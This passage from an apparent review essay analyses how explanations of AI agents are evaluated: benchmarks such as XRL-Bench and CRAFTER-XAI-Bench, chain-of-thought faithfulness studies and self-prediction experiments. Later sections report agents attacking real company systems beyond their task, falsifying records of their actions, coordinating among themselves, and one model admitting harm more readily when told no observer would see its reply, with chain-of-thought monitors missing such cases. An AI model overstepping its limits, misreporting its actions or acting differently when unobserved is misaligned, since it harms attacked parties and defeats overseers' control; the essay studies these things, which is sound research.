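- PGI(k) is the average of |f(s) − f(s′)|, where f is the network's output and s′ is the state s with a little random noise added to the k most important features. Higher is better.
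- PGU(k) is the same average for the k least important features. Lower is better.

The final figures combine the results for different values of k. AIM and AUM closely resemble comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but they count changed actions instead of measuring the drop in a score.

A fifth measure, relative input stability, checks whether similar states get similar explanations. If e and e′ are the importance scores for s and a nearby state s′, it is

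RIS = the largest value, over nearby s′, of ‖(e − e′) / e‖ / ‖(s − s′) / s‖,

with a minimum on the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Lower is better. A method that gave every state the same scores would get a perfect 0, so stability is no evidence that an explanation is true.

TabularSHAP, Xiong and colleagues' own method, came first on AIM and AUM in seven of eight comparisons on the games with numerical states. It trains a set of decision trees to imitate the policy and then explains the trees. But on Cart Pole, the fidelity measures give conflicting results.

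| Method | AIM (lower is better) | AUM (higher is better) | PGI (higher is better) | PGU (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.134 | 0.960 | 0.452 | 0.522 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.260 | 0.837 | 0.654 | 0.311 |
| TabularLIME | 0.613 | 0.564 | 0.646 | 0.329 |

When the test sets features to zero, TabularSHAP scores best of the seven methods, and TabularLIME ranks features backwards, because the action changes less often when its "important" features are removed than when its "unimportant" ones are. When the test adds noise instead, TabularLIME does well and TabularSHAP ranks features backwards. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the noise, arguing that random disturbances lack a solid theoretical basis. But setting features to zero is also a problem in Cart Pole, where zero means that the cart is in the middle, that the pole is upright, or that one of them is still.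 Setting the pole's angle to zero therefore gives the policy the reading for a perfectly balanced pole instead of hiding the angle.

The comparison also favours methods that can give features negative scores. A negative score means that the feature counts against the action, and it isn't obvious whether a large negative score makes the feature important. Xiong and colleagues computed the results both ways and reported the better one. Methods that produce only positive scores get the same result either way, so they don't benefit from this choice.

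Their most persuasive evidence comes from outside the benchmark. In the fighting game Naraka: Bladepoint, a bot kept attacking twice before using a special skill, where an expert player would attack once. TabularSHAP pointed to the feature that records whether the skill is available. Engineers found a bug that prevented the bot from being registered as on the ground after an attack, which made the skill look unavailable. After they fixed it, the bot learned the expert move.

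XRL-Bench evaluates only explanations that are lists of importance scores, which excludes policy graphs, explanations in words and explanations by purpose. "The charge reading mattered" and "it went to recharge" could both be true of the same trip, but XRL-Bench can score only the first. It also has no agents whose real reasons are known, so there is no independent way to tell which measure is right when the measures' results conflict on Cart Pole.

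### Three agents in Crafter

Kim and colleagues built CRAFTER-XAI-Bench to test explanations given in words. Crafter is a two-dimensional game like Minecraft, in which the player gathers materials, makes tools, sleeps and deals with monsters. The researchers trained three policies with different rewards. The Diamond Seeker gets extra reward for progress towards diamonds, the Item Hoarder gets extra reward for a full inventory, and the Pacifist is penalised for attacking monsters. Someone who knows Crafter but not the particular policy should therefore explain at least some of its actions wrongly.

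The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each consisting of a policy, a state and a question.

| Type of question | Scenarios | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Why | 10 | Why does it make a pickaxe and not a sword? |
| What if | 11 | Would its plan change if it knew where a diamond was? |
| Counterfactual | 10 | When will it sleep? |
| Plan | 10 | What will it do in future? |

After an explanation method answers the question, a separate language model, the evaluator, reads the answer and writes five predictions. Each consists of a claim from the explanation, an edit to the state, and the action that the policy should then choose. A program makes the edit and runs the policy, and the score is the share of the five predictions that are correct. The evaluator can misread an explanation, but the policy's action determines whether a prediction is correct.

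This is Chen and colleagues' precision, except that Kim and colleagues' evaluator must always make five predictions, whereas Chen and colleagues' readers could say that an explanation implied nothing about a question. A vague explanation therefore scores badly with Kim and colleagues' evaluator even if it is true.

The plan questions are the closest either benchmark comes to explanations by purpose, but the score doesn't test plans directly, because each prediction covers only the next action. An explanation that correctly says the agent will build a shelter and then sleep gets no credit for predicting sleep unless the evaluator finds an edit after which the agent sleeps immediately.

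### One claim from draft to verdict

Kim and colleagues also propose Faithful Agentic XAI (FAX), a method for writing explanations. It improves on systems in which a language model chooses explanation tools, runs them and puts the results into words. In Crafter, the model has four tools. SHAP scores the importance of features, and HIGHLIGHTS picks out the most important moments of an episode. A third tool searches for small changes to the state that would change the action, and State Editing makes a requested change to the state and runs the policy.

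FAX uses all four to draft an explanation, then checks the draft using only the last two, which Kim and colleagues call "inherently faithful" because they record what the policy actually did. FAX therefore uses SHAP and HIGHLIGHTS to suggest claims but not to confirm them.

Their example is a draft that explains why an agent made a stone pickaxe by claiming that it was giving priority to iron. FAX would check this as follows:

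1. It separates the claim from the rest of the draft.
2. It looks for the claim's source. SHAP may have given iron a high score, or the language model may simply know that players need a stone pickaxe to mine iron. Neither is good enough, so the claim needs a test.
3. It plans an edit that could refute the claim, such as removing the iron from the state. If iron was the reason, the agent should now do something else.
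4. It runs the policy on the edited state.

If the agent makes the pickaxe anyway, FAX marks the claim as refuted and removes it from the explanation or rewrites it. If the agent does something else, the claim counts as corroborated and can stay. If the edit is invalid or the result is ambiguous, the claim is inconclusive, and FAX must leave it out or express it with uncertainty.

The verdict is right if the claim means that the agent made the pickaxe because there was iron nearby. But an agent might make a pickaxe to mine iron it expects to find later, and removing the visible iron wouldn't stop it. A better edit, based on the guaranteed-outcome test, is to fill the agent's inventory with iron and see whether it still makes the pickaxe. FAX could do this, since it allows three tests per claim and can edit the inventory. Its instructions call for tests that separate a claim from rival explanations,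 but the language model has to come up with them.

### What checking added

Kim and colleagues compared FAX with simpler systems, running each one three times on every scenario. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, wrote the explanations for every system except the dashboard, which only displays the tools' outputs. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

| Method | Correct predictions | Fluency | Tokens per question |
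|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard | 0.20 | 0.26 | not reported |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.5K |
| Language model with tools | 0.18 | 0.99 | 6.0K |
| FAX without checking | 0.17 | 0.99 | 14.9K |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.97 | 38.7K |

Every method that uses a language model scores near the maximum for fluency and relevance to the question, so neither score helps a reader tell which explanations to believe. FAX's explanations are much more accurate than the others, although more than half of the predictions drawn from them are wrong. The explanations score highest on "why" questions (0.54) and lowest on counterfactual ones (0.35).

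FAX checks its draft and then rewrites it, so the rewriting alone might have helped. Kim and colleagues tested this by having the model reflect on what to keep, revise or remove in the same drafts, without running any tests. In a separate round of scoring, this version got 0.18 and FAX got 0.40, a difference of 0.22 (95 per cent interval 0.16 to 0.28). Reflection did no better than leaving the draft alone, so a model evidently can't identify which parts of its explanation are false of the policy just by rereading it.

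It is less clear that testing *claims* made the difference. FAX runs edits on a state and can report the results in its explanation. The evaluator then proposes edits to the same state, and the program runs them with the same tool. If the explanation mentions that the agent still made the pickaxe without iron, the evaluator can propose removing the iron and be certain of predicting the result correctly. Kim and colleagues guard against this in a second set of experiments, on tables of data, by counting a prediction that copies an edit from the explanation as only 0.3 of a normal one. They describe no such discount for Crafter. They also acknowledge that they didn't compare FAX with a system that gets as many extra runs of the policy but doesn't aim them at particular claims. Part of the gain may therefore come from having more results to report.

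### Right answers from prior knowledge

The second set of experiments used simple classifiers that predict diabetes, reoffending and credit risk. Kim and colleagues had the evaluator predict whether an edit would raise or lower the classifier's estimate, so guessing would score 0.5. FAX scored 0.70, while a language model with no tools, and so no way of examining the classifier, scored 0.74.

It could do this because high glucose is a well-known sign of diabetes, and a classifier trained on real patients will usually have learned that too. "High glucose raised the estimate" may then be true of the classifier, but the explainer gets credit for finding something out when it only made a good guess. The guess will fail on a classifier that has learned something odd, which is the kind people most need explained.

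To test this, Kim and colleagues removed the most important feature from each dataset and trained new classifiers on the rest. A language model that relies on prior knowledge should now do worse.

| Dataset (feature removed) | No tools, before | No tools, after | FAX, before | FAX, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (glucose) | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Reoffending (prior crimes) | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
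| Credit risk (loan amount) | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Average of the three | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The average of 0.63 is the simple mean of the figures in the paper's table, although the paper's tables give it as 0.60. The text gives an average of 0.68, and 0.54 for reoffending instead of 0.44. Using 0.54 in the table would give an average of 0.66, so the text's figures are inconsistent too.

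The score fell whichever of these figures is used, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the averages. Most of the fall comes from one dataset, and on diabetes the model without tools did better after glucose was removed. The dashboard's average rose from 0.57 to 0.67, although it doesn't use a language model to write its explanations and had no prior knowledge to lose. With 12 questions per dataset, changes of about 0.1 may be noise. The original 0.74 is better evidence of the problem, because it shows that a method can rank first on a faithfulness test without any access to what it explains.

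The tool-less model's 0.14 in Crafter suggests that prior knowledge helps much less there. A more direct check would be to score each explanation of the Pacifist against the Hoarder's policy. An explanation that did just as well on the Hoarder would be an explanation of Crafter, not of the Pacifist. Kim and colleagues have released the policies and all the explanations, so other researchers could easily run this check.

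Mills, Su and colleagues (2023), in *ALMANACS*, addressed the same problem for language models by using only questions with no objectively correct answer, such as moral dilemmas and hiring decisions. Knowing the subject then helps a predictor less in guessing what a particular model will say.

### What else moves the score

The same explanation can get very different scores from different evaluators. When Kim and colleagues replaced Qwen3-32B with the smaller Qwen3-8B as the evaluator, FAX's score fell from 0.46 to 0.28, while the dashboard's fell only from 0.20 to 0.17. FAX still ranked first, but its lead shrank from 0.26 to 0.11. Both evaluators belong to the same model family as the model that wrote the explanations, so they may share its phrasing and mistaken assumptions. Nobody has tested whether reading FAX's explanations helps people predict the agents' actions.

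A better evaluator can also make explanations look less useful. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had a weaker and a stronger language model predict another model's answers to altered questions, with and without that model's explanations. Explanations of answers already given improved the weaker predictor's accuracy by 0.315 on average. The same explanations improved the stronger predictor's accuracy by an average of 0.156, because it needed them less.

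Results also depend on the choice of test cases. Hong and Roth altered questions in several ways, for example by replacing a key word or changing "all" to "some". When they added background facts to the question, explanations appeared to help the stronger model much less, because it could already predict 62.7 per cent of the answers without an explanation. No single way of altering questions was best for every model and type of explanation.

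When the test cases come from the explanation itself, as in Crafter, no two methods are scored on exactly the same test. Simple explanations can get easier tests, so Kim and colleagues advise reading the score together with their measure of informativeness. But a language model assigns the informativeness score too, and it gave every method except the dashboard between 0.84 and 0.90.

The benchmark is also less varied than its 41 scenarios suggest, because they combine ten questions with 14 game states, two of which are one step apart in the same episode. The interval from 0.16 to 0.28 treats the scenarios as independent, so it is probably too narrow. All three agents play the same game, have the same kind of network and receive the state as 104 named features. Editing a feature such as "iron" isn't possible for a robot that sees through a camera, because its input has no such feature.

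### Fixed test states and known answers

Kim and colleagues suggest adding a fixed set of test states that don't depend on the explanation. Every method would then be tested on the same states, and its score could be compared with how well the evaluator predicts without an explanation, a baseline their benchmark lacks. An agent that is walking left will often keep walking left after a small edit, so an evaluator that knows the current action may get many predictions right without understanding the agent.

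Benchmarks for language models already do this. *ALMANACS* has 9,000 test questions for each of two models. The predictor, GPT-4, reads ten similar questions with the model's answers, with or without explanations of those answers, and then predicts the answer to a new question. Averaged over twelve topics, none of the explanation methods beat having no explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* uses 7,000 fixed pairs of cases taken from real datasets, such as two patients who differ in at most two respects. It objects that the test questions language models write are often irrelevant or incoherent, or depend on facts that the explanation never mentioned. Its score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

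gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If a predictor gets 60 per cent right without the explanation and 75 per cent with it, the gain is 0.15 / 0.40 = 0.375.

That formula assumes that a perfect explanation would make every prediction right, which is seldom true. For instance, the model may answer partly at random. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* estimates that, because of this randomness, no explanation of Qwen3-32B could have scored above 0.778 in its tests. The predictor may also misunderstand a good explanation. In Crafter, nobody knows what a perfect explanation would score, so FAX's 0.46 might be close to the limit or far below it.

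Testing on agents whose reasons are known would solve this. An engineer could program one warehouse robot to leave when its charge is low, another to leave every four hours, and a third to leave only if both apply. She could then measure how accurately the evaluator predicts each robot's behaviour when given the true rule. If the evaluator got 90 per cent right, an explanation that raised accuracy from 60 to 75 per cent would have achieved half of the improvement available. Mills and colleagues confirmed in a check of this kind that GPT-4 predicted better with true explanations, so it was at least able to use them. The engineer could also compare each explanation with the rule she wrote, to catch any that improve predictions despite giving the wrong reason.

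No benchmark for agents' policies appears to combine fixed test states with known reasons for the agent's actions. XRL-Bench uses the same recorded states for every method, but nobody knows the right importance scores for them. An engineer could easily program a few simple robots whose reasons are known, but it's unclear how far the results would carry over to trained networks, whose reasons may be messier than any rule an engineer would write. Training a network to imitate one of the robots would partly address this problem, but the network might learn to rely on the clock instead of the charge reading, as the engineer intended, and she would have to run interventions to find out.

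## Explanations that language-model agents give of themselves

Asking a language-model agent why it took an action seems to be an easier way to learn the reason. Many of these agents also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. The agent's answer and its chain of thought are both self-explanations, and they come from the same network that chose the action.

Suppose a language model controls the warehouse robot. If the floor manager asks why it took action a in state s, the model produces an explanation e with probability P(e | s, a). The process that produced the action need not influence the explanation. The model may have learned to leave for the charger every four hours, and also learned from human writing that robots go to chargers because their batteries are low. It will then answer "my battery was low" after every trip, just as it would if the manager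 asked about somebody else's robot.

Reasoning that an agent writes before acting is more plausibly faithful than an explanation it writes afterwards, because the network takes its own text as input and the text can affect the action. But the text can affect the action without correctly describing its causes, and the network also computes a great deal that never appears in the text. A self-explanation is therefore part of the agent's behaviour, and researchers have to test whether it is true, as they would with any other explanation.

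### Planting a hint

One way to test a self-explanation is to add something to the input that will sway the model, then check whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues (2023) did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by showing models a series of multiple-choice questions whose answer was always (A), followed by a new question. The models then chose (A) more often, and biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36 per cent. In their step-by-step reasoning, the models hardly ever mentioned the pattern and instead argued for the wrong answer as if the content of the question supported it.

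The method works because the experimenter knows one of the causes. If the model switches to the hinted answer when the hint is added, the hint probably caused the change. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the test to models trained to reason at length before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

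Newer figures for open models are much higher, but they depend heavily on the grader. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model judged 69.7 per cent of the accounts faithful, while a pipeline that combined text patterns with a locally run model judged 82.6 per cent faithful. The two differed most, by 43 percentage points, on hints that encourage a model to agree with somebody. This is probably because a model can write "the user thinks it's B" without admitting that this is why it chose B, and graders differ on whether that counts as faithful. Researchers would need to use the same hints and the same grader to tell whether the rise from 25 per cent to 70 or 80 is progress. *Lie to Me* also found that models in every family acknowledged hints that apply social pressure less than hints that involve breaking a rule.

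It also matters whether one reads a model's reasoning or its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced an open model, and checked both texts for mentions of the hint.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 3,402 (32.4%) | 5,820 (55.4%) |
| Reasoning omits it | 48 (0.5%) | 1,236 (11.8%) |

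A reader would find the hint mentioned in the reasoning in about 88 per cent of cases and in the answer in about 33 per cent. If mentions in the two places were independent, the hint would appear in the answer alone in about 4 per cent of cases. The actual share is 0.5 per cent, so a hint missing from the reasoning is almost never mentioned in the answer.

*Lie to Me* found a similar gap and describes it as systematic suppression. A more ordinary explanation is that answers are summaries and leave things out. Either way, someone who reads only the answer is misinformed. The 88 per cent figure also overstates the models' faithfulness, since the study looked for keywords, and reasoning that mentions a hint may still deny that it mattered.

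Randomness in a model's answers can make a faithful model look unfaithful. Suppose a model switches to the hinted option on 60 of 200 questions, but would have made 12 of those switches without the hint because it answers partly at random. If it mentions the hint in exactly the other 48 cases, its explanations are all accurate, yet it scores only 80 per cent because the score counts all 60 switches. Rerunning the questions without the hint shows how many switches happen by chance, so that the score can be corrected for them.

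The test is also becoming less useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* points out that better models are less easily swayed by planted cues, which leaves fewer cases to score. It quotes the 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic said it had no viable dedicated evaluations for the faithfulness of reasoning.

### Changing the written reasoning

An experimenter can also leave the question unchanged, edit the chain of thought and let the model continue from there. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes, reworded it or replaced it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same despite these changes, the model probably wasn't relying on the reasoning. The researchers found that models relied on their reasoning heavily in some tasks and hardly at all in others. In most of the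 tasks, larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning by these measures.

The rewording and the filler test two other ways in which reasoning might help. A model could benefit just from having more text to compute over, in which case filler would work equally well. It could also hide information in its exact choice of words, which rewording would destroy. Neither seemed to explain the benefit that Lanham and colleagues saw.

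The results still need careful interpretation. Suppose the robot's model writes "battery at 15 per cent, so I should charge" and the engineer changes 15 to 80. If the robot goes to the charger anyway, the sentence may have had no effect on the action, or the model may have checked the real reading again and corrected the error. If the robot fetches a crate instead, the sentence did influence the action. But that doesn't prove the sentence gives the whole reason, because the model might also have been following the clock, and charging only when the battery was low and it was time to charge.

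These tests bear on the best argument for trusting written reasoning, which is that a model can't easily leave out reasoning it needs. A language model performs a fixed number of layers of computation for each piece of text it produces. It can use a hint within those layers without mentioning it. But if a task requires a long series of steps, each depending on the last, the model can't complete them all within those layers, so it has to write down intermediate results to use them. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) defend a version of this argument in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, where they distinguish reasoning that rationalises an answer from reasoning that computes it.

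If they are right, tests with planted hints give too pessimistic a picture, because using a hint is about as easy as a task can be. But the argument covers only the reasoning that a task requires a model to write out. A model planning forty deliveries may have to write out distances and times but may never need to write why it prefers the north charger. Hard tasks also become easier as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less monitorable than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

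### Asking a model to predict itself

A model that knows why it acts should be able to say how it would act in a case it hasn't met. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2025) tested this by training a model to answer questions about its own hypothetical behaviour, such as whether its response to a given prompt would favour a short-term or a long-term option. For comparison, the researchers trained a second model on records of what the first one did. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second could, even after the researchers deliberately changed that behaviour, but only on simple tasks.

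The comparison can also be made by having someone else predict the model's behaviour with the help of its explanation, as in the counterfactual simulatability tests of the last section. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested 18 models this way, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on yes-or-no questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will leave. Every model's explanations made the predictions more accurate, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, which is between 11.0 and 36.5 per cent of the possible improvement. For the best models, reading the explanation corrected about a third of the mistakes. The conclusion was the same when the predictors read the chain of thought instead.

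Any sensible explanation might help in this way, whoever wrote it. To test this, the study replaced each self-explanation with an explanation from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the same question.

| Family | Gain from its own explanation | Gain from another model's | Other model's gain as a share of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
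| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

Self-explanations did better in all five families, and the differences are too consistent to be chance. The paper takes this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. But the last column, calculated from the other two, shows that an outsider who knew only the answer could provide about nine tenths of the benefit, so these explanations are useful mostly because they give a good account of why anyone would choose that answer.

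The remaining tenth need not come from introspection either. If a model generally treats glucose as more important than age, that assumption will shape both its judgement of a patient and its explanation of the judgement. The explanation would then fit the model's behaviour better than an outsider's would, even though the model never observed its own decision. Whether an explanation comes from introspection or from a general assumption hardly matters to someone who wants to predict the model, but it does matter for the robot on the four-hour clock, whose general knowledge about chargers points to the wrong cause.

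Some explanations were bad despite the average gain. Depending on the model, about 6 to 15 per cent of explanations left all five predictor models wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car drive on and explained that, with equal numbers, it followed a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

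The gain was smallest on moral dilemmas like this one, at 6.0 per cent, and largest on diabetes, at 42.8 per cent. When a changed feature made explanations misleading, it was usually relevant to the task. In predictions of income, for instance, education and occupation were a bigger problem than race, sex or age. This gives little evidence that models conceal biases they have learned not to reveal. They may simply have difficulty describing how they weigh such features.

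All this evidence comes from single judgements in which the models had no obvious reason to misreport. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* leaves open whether its results carry over to an agent that has worked for hours and broken a rule along the way.

### Training models to describe a known rule

As discussed in the last section, we need agents whose reasons somebody knows in advance. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) created some in *Self-Interpretability*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between things such as flats, loans and holidays according to randomly generated preferences, which were weights for how much each attribute counted.

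For example, suppose that the weights for a flat are 60 for natural light, −20 for high ceilings and 30 for quiet. A flat that scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 on these is worth

60 × 0.9 − 20 × 0.5 + 30 × 0.2 = 50,

and one that scores 0.4, 0.1 and 0.8 is worth 46, so the model should learn to prefer the first. The experimenter then asks the model how much weight it gives to each attribute and compares its reply with the real numbers. A model that merely repeated what people usually like would say that it favours high ceilings, and would be wrong.

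Random weights therefore control for the general knowledge that inflated the scores of the diabetes explanations in the last section. A model can't infer that its own weights are 60 and 30 from knowing that people like light and quiet. Plunkett and colleagues found that the models could report their learned weights with some accuracy, although the preference training had taught them only to make choices, not to describe them.

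The researchers then trained the models to give accurate reports. This improved the reports, even for decisions that the models hadn't been trained to make. The improvement on those decisions is important because the models could otherwise have learned only the right numbers for the flats in their training examples.

A rule that researchers install in a short burst of training may be easier for a model to report than one that it picked up gradually from billions of sentences. The weights in the experiment also combine by simple addition, and no list of weights, however honest, could describe the robot that charges only when its battery is low and its hands are empty. Still, the experiment shows that self-description is a skill that training can improve, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found signs that later stages of ordinary training may improve it too. (Reporting a weight correctly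 is evidence of access to it, in Block's sense, and not of experience.)

### When an agent says it is in a simulation

In 2026, during cybersecurity exercises, several of Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. They had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In July, Anthropic reported that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. The evidence was that the models regularly said so in their chains of thought.

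In a later assessment, Anthropic regrets making such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it ...". This time, its researchers went back to points in the recorded runs, edited the evidence the model saw and ran it again.

| Model | Reason in its chain of thought | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The environment is simulated | Clearer signs that it is real | Acknowledged possible harm more often, but behaved much the same |
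| Claude Mythos 5 | The environment is simulated | Unambiguous evidence that it is real | Stood down |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target is real but part of the exercise | Clues that nobody had authorised the attack | Went ahead significantly less often |

The evidence supports Opus 4.7's stated reason fairly well. If the model attacked because it thought the target was in scope, evidence against that should hold it back, and it did. Mythos 5's stated reason is poorly supported, because weakening the belief changed what the model wrote much more than what it did. The belief must still have had some effect, since the model stopped once the evidence against it was conclusive. Anthropic's diagnosis is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way allows it to continue, combined with a reckless willingness to pursue the task. This diagnosis fits both results for Mythos 5.

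Two further findings support the diagnosis. When the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs from the environment without the preceding story, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. And when asked afterwards about possible harm, the model admitted it more readily if told that no outside observer would see the reply. Because the model's account varied with its audience, it is poor evidence of what happened earlier. Anthropic also examined the network's internal activity and says this only weakly suggests a mismatch between what the model stated and its internal state.

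A single run isn't enough to establish why an agent acted as it did. In one run, an unreleased research model concluded that it had reached a replica of the internet, later realised that the internet was real, and immediately stopped its attack. When the researchers reran it, it continued attacking in most cases, so the realisation can't have been sufficient to make it stop.

Anthropic tested monitors that read chains of thought for signs of dangerous conduct. They would have missed this incident because Mythos 5's reasoning made it look as if nothing real was at stake. Like Jacovi and Goldberg's judge, the monitors had a plausible account and no independent check on it.

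### Motives in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them separate, but about 1,200 agents had begun to exchange messages. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' motives, among other questions, in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, more than by a wish to steal answers.

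Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents, with unedited chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files. That was too much to read in six days, so they had other agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, do much of the analysis. These agents labelled the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and could assign several motives to each.

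| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target of their own task | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The top two motives were attributed to 97 and 89 agents, so they overlap almost completely and the table can't show which mattered more. To judge that, METR relies on a further assessment by the analysis agents, which named the scorer as the main motive for around 60 per cent and solutions or records for roughly 30 per cent. METR warns that the two motives are often hard to tell apart and that it had no time to inspect the classifications carefully.

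The agents' actions are better evidence than the labels. They had already found a way to produce the correct answers, but they kept working because they wrongly thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained an answer and fail them for using an unintended route. This resembles the guaranteed-outcome test, since an agent that wanted only the answer had no reason to continue after getting it. The agents might still have wanted a legitimate worked solution to copy, but METR notes that many were already very confident that their tasks had none.

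This only resembles the test, because nobody varied anything. Most of the agents ran on an internal model that OpenAI had withdrawn after the incident, so METR couldn't edit the evidence and run them again, as Anthropic had done. Its account of their motives therefore rests on records and could not be checked by experiment.

The analysis agents add further uncertainty. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5 per cent of the attackers. METR found that it made errors, often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and once described plainly deceptive conduct without making the deception clear. METR can't rule out that the model lied. In about 7 per cent of the records, the agents had also falsified entries about their actions, apparently always as small experiments. They showed no interest in manipulating their chains of thought. Outsiders have less evidence, because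 OpenAI limited the report to thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning and METR had to paraphrase the rest.

METR is more confident that the agents knew they were exceeding their task. It reports strong evidence for this in samples of 10 to 30 records, including one agent that called the attack outside the intended scope and continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". This confidence seems justified, because self-explanations usually fail by leaving out something awkward, which makes an awkward admission stronger evidence than a flattering one. For the same reason, an agent's failure to mention a motive is weaker evidence that it lacked one. METR found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to hide from people, and it says its searches could have missed stronger examples.

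The agents' apparent generosity is harder to interpret. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and a few described this in their reasoning as altruistic. A researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain situations. That might explain the behavior, but investigating it was outside METR's remit. Both explanations could be true, because training would answer "how come?" and helping the others would answer "what for?"

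## What people conclude from explanations in terms of purpose

A reader told that AI agents joined an attack to help one another may conclude more than the records support. The explanation makes sense of the agents' conduct in a familiar way, so the reader may accept it without asking for tests. The reader may also imagine that the agents feel loyal to each other. Researchers have studied both reactions, mostly in separate experiments.

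### Explaining a blue car

In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) studied which explanations of a car's behaviour people prefer. They made 14 short animated films of traffic seen from above, each with one blue car. In one film, the blue car slows before a right turn because a building blocks its view, then stops for two pedestrians. In the first of two studies, 54 people in the United States watched seven films each, knowing where the car was heading, and wrote responses to four requests about each film. Half of them read that the car was self-driving, and the other half read only that it was a car.

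| Type | Request to the writer | An answer about the pedestrians | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Describe the car's actions | It turned right, waited for them and went on | not rated |
| Purpose | Explain why it took these actions over others to reach its goal | To obey the law and keep them safe | 4.8 |
| Influence | Explain how the scene influenced it to take these actions | They were waiting to cross, so it stopped | 4.78 |
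| Counterfactual | Describe changes that would make it act differently | Without them, it could have sped up at once | 4.33 |

Another 382 people then rated the 986 answers that weren't plain descriptions. Each person watched one film and rated 13 explanations of it, partly on whether each was satisfying, complete and detailed enough. These three ratings were correlated, so the researchers averaged them into a single quality score.

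Answers to the purpose request scored slightly higher than counterfactual ones, by 0.09 (95 per cent interval 0.05 to 0.13), but answers to the influence request had a similar advantage of 0.10. People also kept only loosely to the type of explanation requested. Of the 986 answers, 73 per cent mixed at least two types, and 38 per cent of the plain descriptions contained purpose phrases such as "to let" or "in order to".

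Gyevnar and colleagues therefore also asked the raters how far each explanation concerned the car's goals, desires or intentions. This perceived purpose was the best predictor of quality, and of whether people said the explanation helped them judge when to trust the car. It predicted quality even among answers to the influence and counterfactual requests. To check its importance, the researchers left one predictor at a time out of their statistical model and compared a standard measure of fit, on which lower is better. The fit was worse without perceived purpose (14,262) than without mentions of the road layout or traffic laws (14,139) or mentions of other road users (14,108).

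This result is weaker than it sounds, because the same people rated both how much an explanation referred to purpose and how good it was. Someone who liked an explanation may have rated it higher on everything. The counterfactual explanations were also at a disadvantage, because their writers had described how to change the scene, while the raters judged how well they explained why the car behaved as it did. In an earlier experiment by Celar and Byrne, people preferred counterfactual explanations of a program that checked whether drinkers were over the legal limit for driving. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that the results differ because people treat a car as an agent but not such a simple program. The wording of the requests may also be part of the reason.

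Whether the writers thought the car was self-driving made no detectable difference to the ratings. This shows that people explain a self-driving car's actions much as they explain any other car's. Gyevnar and colleagues conclude that people like explanations by purpose equally for people and machines. But the result doesn't show that readers accept such explanations as readily for a machine as for a human driver, because only the writers received different descriptions, and the questions to the raters called the car self-driving in every case.

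### Preferred and false

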